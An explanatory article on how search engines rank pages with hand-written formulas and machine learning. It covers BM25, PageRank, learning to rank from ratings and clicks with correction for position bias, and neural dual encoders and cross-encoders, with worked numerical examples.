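# Machine Learning in Search Ranking and Its Effect on People's Access to Information

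## How does a search engine order pages, and what does it mean for the order to be learned?

A web search engine takes a few words from a user and returns a list of web pages, ordered to put the most useful first. The order matters because few people read far down the list. Google, the most widely used engine, says its index holds hundreds of billions of pages and other items, of which thousands or even millions may match one query. Google began as a research prototype at Stanford. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, a 1998 paper by its founders, Brin and Page, noted that the number of pages had grown by orders of magnitude, while people would still look at only the first few tens of results.

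A search engine's ranking function gives each page a score for a query, based on measured properties called signals, such as how often a query word occurs on the page. In the 1990s, engineers mostly wrote ranking functions by hand. Since then, they have increasingly used machine learning, in which a program sets its own internal numbers by fitting them to examples. A function learned this way can capture patterns that nobody thought to write down, but it is usually harder for people to understand.

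### One query, from crawl to results page

Much of the work of answering a query such as "bicycle repair shops", an example from Google's guide for website owners, happens before anyone types it. Programs called crawlers download pages and follow the links on them to find more. The engine then indexes the pages by analysing their text, grouping those with similar content, picking one page to represent each group, and recording properties such as language and country. Google does not guarantee site owners that it will crawl or index their pages. A page that the crawler cannot reach, or that is left out of the index, has no position in the results for any query, however good the ranking function is.

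The central data structure is an inverted index, which lists the pages that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. For the query "bicycle repair shops", the engine looks up each word and merges the three lists to get a set of candidate pages without opening any of them. Engines often expand the query first. Pandu Nayak, a Google search engineer, demonstrated this in a call during the US government's antitrust case against the company. According to the notes, published as the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google's internal debugging window showed "umass" rewritten as "University of Massachusetts".

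There may still be millions of candidates, and the best methods of judging a page are too slow to apply to all of them, so engines rank in stages. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a first stage that retrieves some number of texts from the whole collection, followed by stages that each reorder the list from the stage before. Early stages use signals that are quick to compute and leave the slower ones for later. *The Expando-Mono-Duo Design Pattern for Text Ranking* (2021) explains that slower and richer models become practical when each has a smaller set to process. If a model needs a hundredth of a second per page, it would take nearly three hours to process a million candidates but only one second to process a hundred. The drawback is that the later, more careful models never evaluate a page that the first stage misses.

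The last step is to lay out the results page. Organic (unpaid) results share the page with advertisements and with special blocks that depend on the query. On Google, a search for "bicycle repair shops" will likely show local businesses and no pictures, while "modern bicycle" is more likely to show pictures. Users in Paris and Hong Kong get different shops. Since 2024, Google has also shown an AI Overview at the top of the page for some queries. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the remedies ruling in the antitrust case, explains that a language model writes this text by summarising the search results. Ranking therefore still matters, because it determines which results the model can summarise.

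### A ranking function written by hand

Most ranking functions score each page separately and then sort by score. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) sets out the theory behind this. If an engine orders pages by their probability of being relevant, given the data it has, no other order will do better on that data. Robertson and Zaragoza assume that a page is either relevant or not, and that its relevance does not depend on the other pages in the list. They concede that both assumptions are arguable. For example, a second copy of an article is as relevant as the first, but it is no use to someone who has just read the first.

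Out of this theory came BM25, a formula from the 1990s that researchers still use as a baseline and that many systems still use to retrieve candidates. Nayak described Google's traditional approach to ranking as being in its style. In the version that needs no relevance judgements, the score of a page is the sum, over the words of the query, of

tf / (k1 × (1 − b + b × dl / avdl) + tf) × log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

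Here tf is the number of times the word occurs on the page, dl is the length of the page, and avdl is the average length of pages in the collection. N is the number of pages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The engineer chooses the constants k1 and b.

The second factor, the logarithm, gives rare words more weight. If "bicycle" appears on 1,000 pages in a collection of a million and "shops" appears on 100,000, "bicycle" gets a weight of about 6.9 (with natural logarithms) and "shops" gets about 2.2. A match on "bicycle" therefore counts for about three times as much.

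The first factor grows with the number of occurrences, but with diminishing returns. On a page of average length, with k1 at 1.5, one occurrence gives 0.40, two give 0.57, ten give 0.87 and a hundred give 0.99, and the factor never reaches 1. The returns diminish because a word count is only evidence of whether the page is about the topic, and once that is settled, further repetition adds nothing. The exact curve the theory implied was complicated, so the designers picked a simple one with the same general shape.

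The parameter b adjusts the score for page length. A page may be long because its author is wordy, in which case its word counts should be reduced, or because it covers more material, in which case they shouldn't. Robertson and Zaragoza treat real collections as a mixture of the two, and b sets how much of the reduction to apply, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. With b at 0.75, a single occurrence on a page of twice the average length scores 0.28 instead of 0.40.

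Anyone with a calculator can check why BM25 ranked one page above another. But the formula matches only the words in the query, so a page headed "We fix bikes" scores zero for "bicycle repair shops" if it never uses any of those three words.

BM25 also doesn't measure a page's quality. PageRank, the signal that made Google famous, addresses this by treating links as endorsements. A page's PageRank is (1 − d) plus d times the sum, over all the pages that link to it, of each page's PageRank divided by its number of outgoing links. A link therefore counts most when it comes from an important page with few outgoing links. The definition is circular, but a computer can solve it by starting with a guess and recalculating until the numbers settle. Brin and Page describe a "random surfer" who keeps clicking links but occasionally gets bored and starts again on a random page; a page's PageRank reflects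 how often the surfer lands there. They usually set d to 0.85, which in their formula means the surfer follows a link 85% of the time.

Early Google combined such pieces with weights that people chose. Each occurrence of a query word had a type, such as in the title, in the text of an incoming link, or in large or small print, and each type had a weight. Beyond a certain count, further occurrences added nothing to the score, much as in BM25. For queries of several words, the engine also sorted the distance between matches into ten classes, from an exact phrase to "not even close", and weighted those too. It then combined the total with PageRank. Brin and Page called finding good values for the weights "something of a black art". They had trusted users rate results, then checked how each change to the ranking function affected the searches already rated.

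### What changes when the function is learned

That last procedure is already close to learning, and so is choosing k1 and b. The theory behind BM25 gives no guidance on their values, so researchers try many settings on queries for which people have already judged the pages, and keep the settings that work well. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of k1 between 1.2 and 2 and of b between 0.5 and 0.8 do reasonably well in many circumstances, though the best values vary with the kind of document and query. Machine learning automates this search and extends it to far more numbers.

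The parameters are the numbers that the procedure may adjust. A very small learned ranking function might compute a page's score as w1 times its BM25 score plus w2 times its PageRank, with w1 and w2 as its only parameters. The training data are examples of what the function should produce. Microsoft released one such dataset, drawn from old labels for its search engine Bing, with more than 30,000 queries. Each row describes one query and one page using 136 signals and gives a relevance grade from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (perfectly relevant). Signals that engineers wrote by hand can also be inputs to a learned function. A lecture titled *Learning to Rank* (2014) lists BM25 and PageRank as candidates, along with the readability of the text and the likelihood that the page is spam.

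The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the function is on the training data. One simple loss is the squared difference between a page's grade and the function's score, averaged over all the examples. If a page has grade 3 and the function gives it 2.2, the squared difference is 0.64. Ranking functions are generally trained with losses that compare pages with each other, since only the order matters. Training works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times.

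Engineers choose the signals, the form of the function, the loss and the examples, and training then sets the parameters, without anyone stating what a good page is. What counts as relevant therefore depends on the labels, which may come from human raters or from click logs. In click logs, the top results get more clicks partly because of their position.

A function with enough parameters can also memorise its examples, so researchers test it on data kept out of training. *Introducing LETOR 4.0 Datasets* (Qin and Liu, 2013) describes a benchmark whose data is already divided for this purpose. It also includes signals, judgements and evaluation tools, so that different teams can compare their methods on equal terms. A good result on held-out queries shows that the function has learned something that applies to queries and pages like those in the collection, but not that it will still work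 well when the web changes or when site owners start tailoring their pages to it.

### Scoring an order: NDCG

Researchers usually judge whether one order is better than another using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which goes back to Järvelin and Kekäläinen's *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*. They argued that older measures, which count a page as either relevant or not, fail to credit a system for finding the highly relevant pages and putting them first.

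Suppose an engine shows three pages with grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order. Each page's gain is 2^grade − 1, so the gains are 7, 0 and 3. Each gain is divided by a discount, log2(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place, about 1.58 for second and 2 for third. The sum of the results, called DCG, is 7 + 0 + 1.5 = 8.5. The best possible order, 3, 2, 0, has a DCG of about 8.89. NDCG is the actual DCG divided by the best possible DCG, about 0.96 here.

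Mistakes at the top lower NDCG much more than mistakes further down. If the engine swaps the first two pages and puts the useless one first, NDCG falls to about 0.67.

NDCG figures from different studies may not be comparable, because researchers use more than one formula under that name. *NDCG (Normalized Discounted Cumulative Gain)*, a reference page, describes both the version above and an older one that uses plain grades as gains and a slightly different discount. Under the older formula, the same 3, 0, 2 scores about 0.85. NDCG also measures order relative to the pages available, so a poor set of pages can get a perfect score. If the three best pages the engine has are graded 1, 0 and 0, showing them in that order scores 1.

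### Neural networks and language models

Unlike the two-parameter function above, which can only add up signals that someone has already defined, a neural network can build its own. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. With enough units, the network can represent very complex relations between its inputs and outputs, but engineers cannot say what any single parameter means.

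A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The standard task, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes it in its findings, is to predict the most likely next token (a short word or a small unit of language) from the tokens before it. Some models used in search instead learn to fill in hidden words in the middle of a text. In both cases the correct answers are already in the text, so developers can train on huge amounts of it, mostly from public web pages, without paying anyone to label it. This first phase of training is called pre-training.

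Most large language models today are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and the largest have billions of parameters. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list by mixing in information from other tokens, using learned weights for how much each one should count. "Shop" can therefore have different numbers in "repair shop" and in "shop for a bicycle". A pre-trained model is useful for ranking because it has already learned a lot about which words go together. With some further training on queries and pages, it can match "We fix bikes" to a search for bicycle repair.

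### Where the learning sits

Real search engines combine hand-specified and learned signals. Engineers choose the formula and thresholds for a hand-specified signal and can inspect them, whereas a learned signal comes from a model whose parameters have no individual meaning. In the research literature, systems commonly use keyword search for the first stage and transformers for later ones. *The Expando-Mono-Duo Design Pattern for Text Ranking* described this arrangement in 2021 as still popular, although retrieval with learned representations was gaining ground.

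The antitrust case revealed how Google combines ranking signals. According to U.S. Department of Justice notes of the Nayak call, Google uses more than 100 raw signals, some built with machine learning and some traditional. It adds up their logarithms with weights to form a handful of broader signals, then combines those into one final score. In the Department's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Hyung-Jin Kim, another Google engineer, said that almost every signal is "hand-crafted", except for two built on language models. He explained that this lets engineers know what to fix when something breaks.

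Data also shape most of these "hand-crafted" signals, though. Kim explained that Google takes data such as page content, clicks and human raters' grades and runs a regression, a standard statistical method of fitting a curve. Engineers then work out the thresholds. These signals are distinct because an engineer can look at the curve and adjust it.

There are reasons to be cautious about Kim's "almost every". Nayak had named another learned signal less than three weeks earlier. Google's lawyers were on both calls while the court was deciding what data the company must share with rivals, and Kim argued repeatedly that rivals could use such data to copy Google's hand-set curves, so Google had an interest in emphasizing the work done by hand. More fundamentally, the number of signals of each kind doesn't show how much they affect the order. One learned signal that decides the order of the top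 ten could matter more to users than fifty hand-specified signals that rarely change it.

It is therefore more useful to ask how much of a search engine's order is learned, and at which stage, than to ask whether it "uses AI". The answer affects quality, meaning whether learned ranking puts better pages and better answers in front of people than formulas did. It also affects people who search, who may believe what comes first, and people whose websites depend on being found. Finally, it affects opacity and power, since a score with no readable rule behind it is hard to explain or contest, and the companies with the most users also collect the most clicks to learn from.

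## How is a ranking function trained from ratings and clicks?

Training a ranking function requires a loss function and labelled examples. Engineers have had workable loss functions since about 2010. Good labels are harder to get, because human ratings are scarce and clicks depend partly on where the search engine placed each page.

### Pages, pairs and lists

The simplest approach, pointwise training, compares each page's score with its grade. However, a low error doesn't guarantee a good order. Suppose page A has grade 3 and page B has grade 2. Scores of 2.4 for A and 2.6 for B give an average squared error of only 0.36, but they put the worse page first. Scores of 1 for A and 0 for B give the right order, but their average squared error is 4.

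Pairwise training takes two pages for the same query and considers only which should come first. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes the version that he and others developed at Microsoft. RankNet turns the gap between two scores into a probability that A belongs above B:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A is the better page, the loss is −log P. When A scores 1 point higher than B, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. When A scores 1 point lower, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. A tie gives a loss of 0.69, so training still pushes the two scores apart. The loss shrinks towards zero as A's score rises further above B's, and grows roughly in line with the gap when A's score is far below B's.

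RankNet trains on pairs of pages with one page in each pair marked as preferred, so it doesn't need grades. The preferences can contradict each other, which is useful when they come from several people or from clicks.

Listwise training computes one loss for a whole list of pages. A common version converts the pages' scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses the negative natural log of the relevant page's share as the loss. If three pages score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second page is the relevant one, the loss is about 1.41, and training can lower it by raising that page's score or by lowering either of the others.

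### Making the top of the list count

RankNet treats every misordered pair alike, but people mostly look at the top of the list. Burges gives the example of a list with 13 misordered pairs. Moving the top page down three places and the lowest relevant page up five reduces that number to 11, an improvement by RankNet's measure. If the list has only two relevant pages, at ranks 1 and 15, the same move cuts NDCG from 0.77 to 0.44.

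Training directly on NDCG is difficult because NDCG depends on the scores only through the order they produce. A small change to a parameter usually leaves the order unchanged, so NDCG stays the same, but it jumps when two pages change places. Training needs a slope to follow, and Burges, Ragno and Le point out in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* that the slope here is always either zero or undefined.

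Their method, LambdaRank, gets around this by specifying the slopes directly instead of deriving them from a loss:

1. Score all the pages for a query and sort them.
2. For each pair of pages with different grades, work out how much NDCG would change if those two swapped places and nothing else moved.
3. Multiply that change by RankNet's own push on the pair, which is 0.73 when the better page is 1 point behind and 0.27 when it is 1 point ahead.
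4. Push the better page up and the worse page down by that amount, and add up the pushes on each page. The total is the page's lambda.
5. Change the parameters slightly so that the scores move in the direction of the lambdas, and start again.

The second step makes a large difference. Suppose a grade-3 page sits one place below a useless page. Swapping them changes DCG by 7 × (1 − 0.631), about 2.58, if they are at ranks 1 and 2, but only by about 0.08 if they are at ranks 9 and 10. For the same gap in scores, training therefore pushes the scores of the top pair roughly 31 times as strongly.

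LambdaMART applies the same idea to decision trees. A decision tree is a series of tests on a page's signals, such as whether its BM25 score is above some threshold, and each path through the tests ends in a number. The program calculates the lambdas for every page in the training data, fits a small tree that predicts them, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to each page's score. It then recalculates the lambdas and fits another tree to them. A page's final score is the sum of the amounts added by all the trees. Burges notes that a new tree can make the rankings for some queries worse, as long as the total improves.

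The claim that invented slopes lead to the best NDCG isn't obvious, but Burges supports it with experiments. One test nudges the trained parameters in random directions to see whether NDCG ever rises. If NDCG falls in all of 459 directions, we can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would raise it. A combination of LambdaMART models won the main track of Yahoo's 2010 ranking competition, and XGBoost, a software library for training decision trees, still uses a LambdaMART-based objective by default for ranking.

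### Two sources of labels

Search engines give their human raters written guidelines. On the five-point scale researchers commonly use, a 2 means a page is basically relevant, while a 3 or 4 also reflects qualities such as authority and timeliness. Rating pages is slow and expensive. The largest public dataset with both ratings and clicks, Baidu-ULTR, comes from the Chinese search engine Baidu. It has ratings for 7,008 queries and clicks from more than 1.2 billion search sessions.

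*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) describes two further limits of ratings. Raters can't judge every page, so engineers send them only the promising ones and usually treat the rest as irrelevant. Raters also have to guess what the people who type a query want. Someone who searches for "jaguar" knows whether they mean the car or the animal, and clicks accordingly.

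Clicks cost almost nothing to collect, and search engines keep receiving new ones as the web changes. Large engines use them heavily, as Google does in a system called Navboost. But a click is a choice from a particular list of results, and the order of the list affects which result people choose.

### What people look at and what they click

Joachims, Granka and colleagues measured this effect in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) by tracking students' eyes as they used Google. The students answered ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, and chose their own queries. Five other people later judged how promising each result looked from its title and summary, without seeing the original order.

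In the first phase, which produced usable eye recordings from 29 students, the students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often. That could mean that Google had put the better page first. So in a second phase, with 22 students, the researchers secretly altered some of the results pages. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page of results in reverse order. None of the students, when asked afterwards, said they had suspected anything.

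The table counts the results pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

If position had no effect, users would choose the better result equally often in either place. In Google's order, they chose it 19 times out of 20 when it was first, and 2 out of 7 when it was second. The numbers are small and several clicks come from the same student, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the swapped pages show the same pattern. Researchers use the term position bias for the tendency to click results because they are ranked higher. Part of it comes from people never looking further down. These students did look at the second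 result, though, so Joachims and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trust in Google's judgement.

Relevance still affected clicks. When the researchers reversed the order of the results, people clicked further down the list, with the average rank of a clicked result going from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The researchers also treated clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, they probably prefer the third. In the first phase, these preferences matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time.

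These comparisons are flawed as training data, however, because a skipped result is always above the clicked one, so every preference contradicts the existing order. Joachims and colleagues explained in a 2016 paper that a function trained on them tends to reverse the list unless engineers add further rules.

### Correcting for position

The more common remedy starts from a simple model of a click, in which a user clicks a result if they examine it and find it relevant:

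P(click) = P(user examines that rank) × P(page is relevant)

The chance of a click can be modeled as the chance that a user examines the result, which depends only on its rank, times the page's relevance, which depends only on the query and the page. Suppose users examine the result at rank 1 80% of the time and the result at rank 4 20% of the time. Two pages are each shown 1,000 times, and the page at rank 1 gets 80 clicks while the page at rank 4 gets 40. Users examined the first page about 800 times, so its relevance is 80/800, or 0.10. They examined the second about 200 times, so its relevance is 40/200, or 0.20. The second page is therefore twice as relevant as the first, even though it got half as many clicks.

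Inverse propensity weighting builds this correction into training. It weights each click by 1/θ, where the propensity θ is the probability that a user examines the rank where the result appears. In this example, a click at rank 1 counts 1.25 times and a click at rank 4 counts 5 times. A result with relevance r gets a click with probability θ × r each time it is shown, so its average contribution per showing is θ × r × 1/θ = r, which doesn't depend on position.

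During training, the program multiplies the loss for each clicked page by that click's weight. Because the weight depends on the rank and not on the query, the method also works for queries that only one person has typed. Joachims and colleagues prove that, with enough data, stray clicks on irrelevant pages don't change which function scores best, provided that people who examine a relevant page are more likely to click it than people who examine an irrelevant one.

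The proof holds only if every relevant page has some chance of being seen, because weighting can't correct for a page that gets no clicks. When that chance is tiny, a single click can count as a hundred, which makes training erratic, so engineers usually cap the weights and accept a little bias. The basic model also assumes that an examined page is equally likely to be clicked at any rank. The students' trust in Google contradicts this assumption, and correcting for that trust requires a richer model.

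Training on clicks also requires an estimate of how often users examine each rank, which clicks alone may not reveal. A click rate of 8% fits a propensity of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.1, but it fits 0.4 and 0.2 equally well. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) note that many combinations can generally explain the same clicks, while existing methods report a single best guess without indicating how reliable it is. Their model produces a range of plausible values for each quantity.

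Moving results around gives a better estimate of how position affects clicks. For a week, the 2016 team swapped the top result on a search engine for scientific articles with a randomly chosen result from the first 21. Since the page itself stayed the same, any change in its click rate had to come from its position. The team estimated that users looked at the least examined rank about 0.12 times as often as the top rank. A ranking function trained on 21 days of clicks, with weights based on these estimates, then beat the engine's hand-written function on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a function trained on the same clicks without weights, it won on 95 queries and lost on 60.

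### Does the correction work at a large engine?

Most studies of these methods simulate the clicks, often using the same model of users that the correction assumes, so it is not surprising that the corrections work. Baidu-ULTR allowed a harder test, and its creators reported that four standard corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected flaws in that experiment, partly because all of its models had scored worse than a random order. They rebuilt it with about 1.8 million search sessions for training and 6,985 expert-rated queries for testing.

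The data did contain strong position bias, and the corrections consistently improved predictions of what users would click. But better click predictions didn't reliably lead to better rankings by the experts' ratings. With inputs from the team's own language model, training on raw clicks gave a DCG of 7.55 for the top ten results with a pointwise loss, 7.84 with a listwise loss and 8.23 with LambdaRank. Adding a correction to any of these changed DCG by about 0.1 at most, and sometimes lowered it. The choice of loss therefore affected DCG several times more than the correction did.

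More surprisingly, plain BM25 scored 9.54 and beat every function trained on clicks, including those that used BM25 as an input. One likely reason is that the training and test pages differed. Clicks come only from the ten or so results that Baidu showed, most of which were decent, so the functions had few bad pages to learn from, while the experts also rated pages from much further down. Another possibility is that raters and users want different things, in which case the experts' ratings are the wrong test of a function trained to serve users.

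A year later, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, used a smaller part of the Baidu data and found clicks more useful. Their inputs included a score from a strong pre-trained model. Training on raw clicks gave an NDCG of 0.495, compared with 0.477 for BM25. Standard inverse propensity weighting gave 0.493, so correcting for position alone again did not improve the ranking.

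The team argued that the model of a click was too simple. About two-thirds of the sessions with any clicks had exactly one click, and only 1.2% had more than two. People stop clicking once they have what they need, so they don't click many relevant results they have seen. Adding a second weight to account for this raised NDCG to 0.502, a small but statistically significant gain.

Researchers have identified many other distortions in clicks. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) lists trust in the engine, results that stand out from their neighbours, and the selection of which results appear, and notes that most methods deal with only one distortion. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds differences between users. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning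 to Rank* (2023), an entry in a competition on the Baidu data, notes that some clicks are invalid or come from deliberate attacks.

The correction is mathematically sound, but correcting for position alone has made little or no difference to expert-rated quality on the best public data from a large commercial engine, Baidu. The success on the scientific search engine is evidence for the correction, although that engine was small, its original ranking function was hand-written, and the comparison was judged by clicks. Baidu's ranking was already strong, which leaves less room for improvement and makes the effect of position harder to separate from that of relevance.

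Labels written by language models can now avoid some of these problems. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) used a model that followed the raters' guidelines and graded about 2.6 million query-page pairs in 7.6 hours on eight processors. On Baidu's common queries, a ranking function trained on clicks did slightly better than one trained on these labels, with an NDCG of 0.627 against 0.620. On rare queries, where clicks are sparse, the function trained on the model's labels did better, with 0.621 against 0.571.

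According to the team, the language model is good at judging whether a text matches a query, while clicks carry more information about a page's quality and authority. The model also graded more leniently than human raters, giving far fewer pages a 0. Combining the model's judgments with clicks worked better than using either alone.

### How clicks can keep a page in place

The clicks an engine learns from depend on the order it has already chosen. Suppose two pages each have a relevance of 0.2, and the engine puts one at rank 1 and the other at rank 4. With the examination rates above, the first gets 160 clicks per 1,000 showings and the second gets 40. A function trained on the raw counts scores the first page higher and keeps it on top, where it gets another 160 clicks in the next 1,000 showings. A new page that never reaches the first screen may get no clicks at all, however relevant it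 is.

Correct weights would break this loop, but only if the rest of the model is right too. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines models that learn relevance and position effects together from clicks. If such a model can represent both accurately, the engine's earlier ranking does no harm. If it makes systematic errors that correlate with where the engine placed the pages, training amplifies the bias. Real ranking functions always leave something out, so the paper recommends checking for this correlation and collecting some randomised data where possible.

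Exploration means deliberately showing pages in different positions from those the current function gives them. It gives overlooked pages a chance to be clicked, and it reveals how much a page's position contributed to its clicks, but some users get a worse list. Shuffling the whole results page would give the cleanest data and the worst results, so milder designs swap neighbouring results or move one result at a time, for a small share of searches. Exploration among the top 20 results still doesn't help a page at rank 500, because that page stays where it is.

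### Testing a change on live users

Before adopting a new ranking function, search engines compare it with the old one on real searches. In an A/B test, the engine randomly assigns some users to the new function and others to the old, then compares measures such as how often each group clicks or has to search again. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond chance comes from the new function. But people and their queries vary, so detecting small improvements takes large samples. The usual formula gives about 160,000 searches in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 50.5% in the share of searches that lead to a click.

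Interleaving needs far less data than testing each ranking function on separate users, because each user compares both functions without knowing it. The engine merges the two rankings into one list. Typically, the functions take turns adding their highest-ranked remaining page, and a coin toss decides which goes first. The engine then credits each click to the function that supplied the page. Both functions get a similar share of the high positions, so position bias largely cancels out. The scientific search engine's result of 87 wins to 48 came from a test like this with only 218 queries.

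Interleaving can't test a new page layout or an answer box, because the two versions can't share one list, and it shows only which function attracts more clicks. An A/B test can use broader measures, but these also need interpretation. Fewer clicks might mean that the results got worse, as in the reversed lists the students saw, or that people found the answer without leaving the page.

### What a click cannot show

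People choose a result from its title and summary, before reading the page. In the 2005 experiment, the preferences inferred from clicks matched judgements of the summaries 83% of the time and of the pages 78% of the time. That difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but it is what one would expect if some summaries make their pages seem more relevant than they are. Engines can also record how long a person stays on a page, though earlier studies that Joachims and colleagues review reached conflicting conclusions about whether reading time indicates relevance.

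None of these records show whether the page was accurate. Someone who searches for the right dose of a medicine usually doesn't know it already, so a confident wrong answer can satisfy them as well as a correct one. In either case they click, read and stop searching, which leaves the same log entry. Clicks partly reflect reputation, since people recognise sites they trust, but familiarity isn't a reliable guide to accuracy. Inverse propensity weighting doesn't help here, because it estimates what people would click if they examined every result equally. To reward accuracy, a search engine needs labels from someone who has checked the information, or signals that stand in for such a check.

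## How do neural networks match a query to a page by meaning?

Ratings and clicks teach a ranking function which pages people prefer, but the function still needs signals that connect a query to what a page is about. BM25 only counts shared words, so "We fix bikes" scores zero for "bicycle repair shops". Search logs contain many such pairs, and *Learning Deep Structured Semantic Models for Web Search using Clickthrough Data* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2013) lists several from a commercial search engine. Someone who types "ccra" wants the Canada Revenue Agency, and a good page for the misspelled query "motocycle loans" has a title about auto financing.

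### Texts as lists of numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text. Training adjusts the network until texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings is to take their dot product, which means multiplying the first number in one list by the first in the other, doing the same for each later pair, and adding up the results. Here is an invented example with three numbers per text.

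| Text | Embedding | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|
| "bicycle repair shops" (the query) | 0.6, 0.8, 0.0 | |
| "We fix bikes" | 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.94 |
| "A history of bicycle shops" | 0.6, 0.0, 0.8 | 0.36 |

For "We fix bikes", the dot product is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.0 × 0.3 = 0.94. BM25 would put the history page first, because that page contains two of the three query words. Many systems also divide the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, which gives the cosine similarity, so that a text can't score well just because its vector contains large numbers.

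In this example, the three positions could stand for cycling, mending and the past. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of positions, and nobody assigns them meanings. Huang and colleagues looked at which words produced high values at particular positions in their model. At one position, the words included "automotive", "wheels" and "cars", which are related. At another, they included "bear", "hunting", "texas" and "tucson", whose connection is less clear.

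### Dual encoders

A dual encoder embeds the query and the page separately and compares the two embeddings. The page's embedding doesn't depend on the query, so the engine can compute it when it indexes the page. When a query arrives, only the query has to go through the network.

Engineers train a dual encoder on queries that each come with a positive page, which is relevant, and some negative pages, which are not. Wei, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, give the standard contrastive loss:

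loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the positive page's score, the sum runs over the negative pages' scores s⁻, and the temperature τ is a constant that engineers choose. Apart from τ, this is the listwise loss from the previous section. In the example above, with τ at 0.2, the bike shop gets a share of 0.95 against the history page, and the loss is 0.05. If the negative page had scored 0.90 instead of 0.36, the share would be 0.55 and the loss 0.60. The model therefore learns most from negatives that score nearly as well as the positive page.

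That makes the choice of negatives important. Huang and colleagues used four randomly chosen pages that users had not clicked. Random pages are easy to get but usually too easy to rule out, and a network learns little about bicycle repair from a page about tomato soup. A common method is to process many queries at once and use each query's positive page as a negative for all the others, so a batch of 100 queries gives each one 99 negatives with almost no extra computation. Researchers also add "hard" negatives, such as pages that BM25 ranks highly but that don't answer the query, or pages that the half-trained network wrongly ranks near the top.

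After training, the engine has to find the page embeddings closest to the query's. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a collection of retrieval tests, reports that comparing a query with every one of a million texts took 14 to 20 milliseconds on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100 billion pages would take about half an hour. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One version sorts the page embeddings into groups beforehand. With a million pages in 1,000 groups, the engine compares the query with the centre of each group, then with the 10,000 or so pages in the ten closest groups. This takes about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million, but it will sometimes miss a good page in one of the other groups.

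### Two early dual encoders: DSSM and DPR

DSSM, which Huang and colleagues built at Microsoft, was an early neural dual encoder for web search. It broke each word into overlapping groups of three letters, so that "good" became "#go", "goo", "ood" and "od#". A vocabulary of 500,000 words needed only 30,621 such groups. Splitting words this way also made the model tolerant of spelling mistakes. For example, "motocycle" shares seven of its nine groups with "motorcycle". The team trained DSSM on about 100 million pairs, each made up of a query and the title of a page that users clicked.

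Researchers tested DSSM on 16,510 queries, each with about 15 pages that people had rated. DSSM's NDCG for the top ten results was 0.498, compared with 0.455 for BM25. For the top result alone, it was 0.362, compared with 0.308. The test was narrow because it used only page titles and had DSSM reorder a short list rather than search a whole index. DSSM also ignored word order, and transformers have since replaced this design.

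Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), which Facebook researchers introduced in 2020, used the same two-part design with BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and later used in its own search engine. "Dense" refers to embeddings, in which nearly every number is nonzero, whereas a list of word counts is mostly zeros. Thakur and colleagues found that DPR scored an NDCG of 0.474 on Natural Questions, a set of real questions with answers in Wikipedia, while BM25 scored 0.329. But DPR had been trained on Natural Questions, and it scored lower than BM25 on all 17 other collections in the comparison. Within a year, dual encoders with better training outperformed it.

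### Cross-encoders

A dual encoder compresses a page into a single embedding before anyone has asked a question about it. A bike shop's page may cover prices, opening hours and which brands it repairs, and the same embedding has to serve queries about all of these. A cross-encoder takes the query and the page together as one text, so every word of the query can affect how the network represents every word of the page. It outputs a single relevance score.

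In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) showed that BERT could substantially improve passage ranking. They joined the query and a passage into one input of at most 512 tokens and trained BERT to estimate the probability that the passage was relevant. BM25 supplied 1,000 candidate passages per query, and BERT reordered them.

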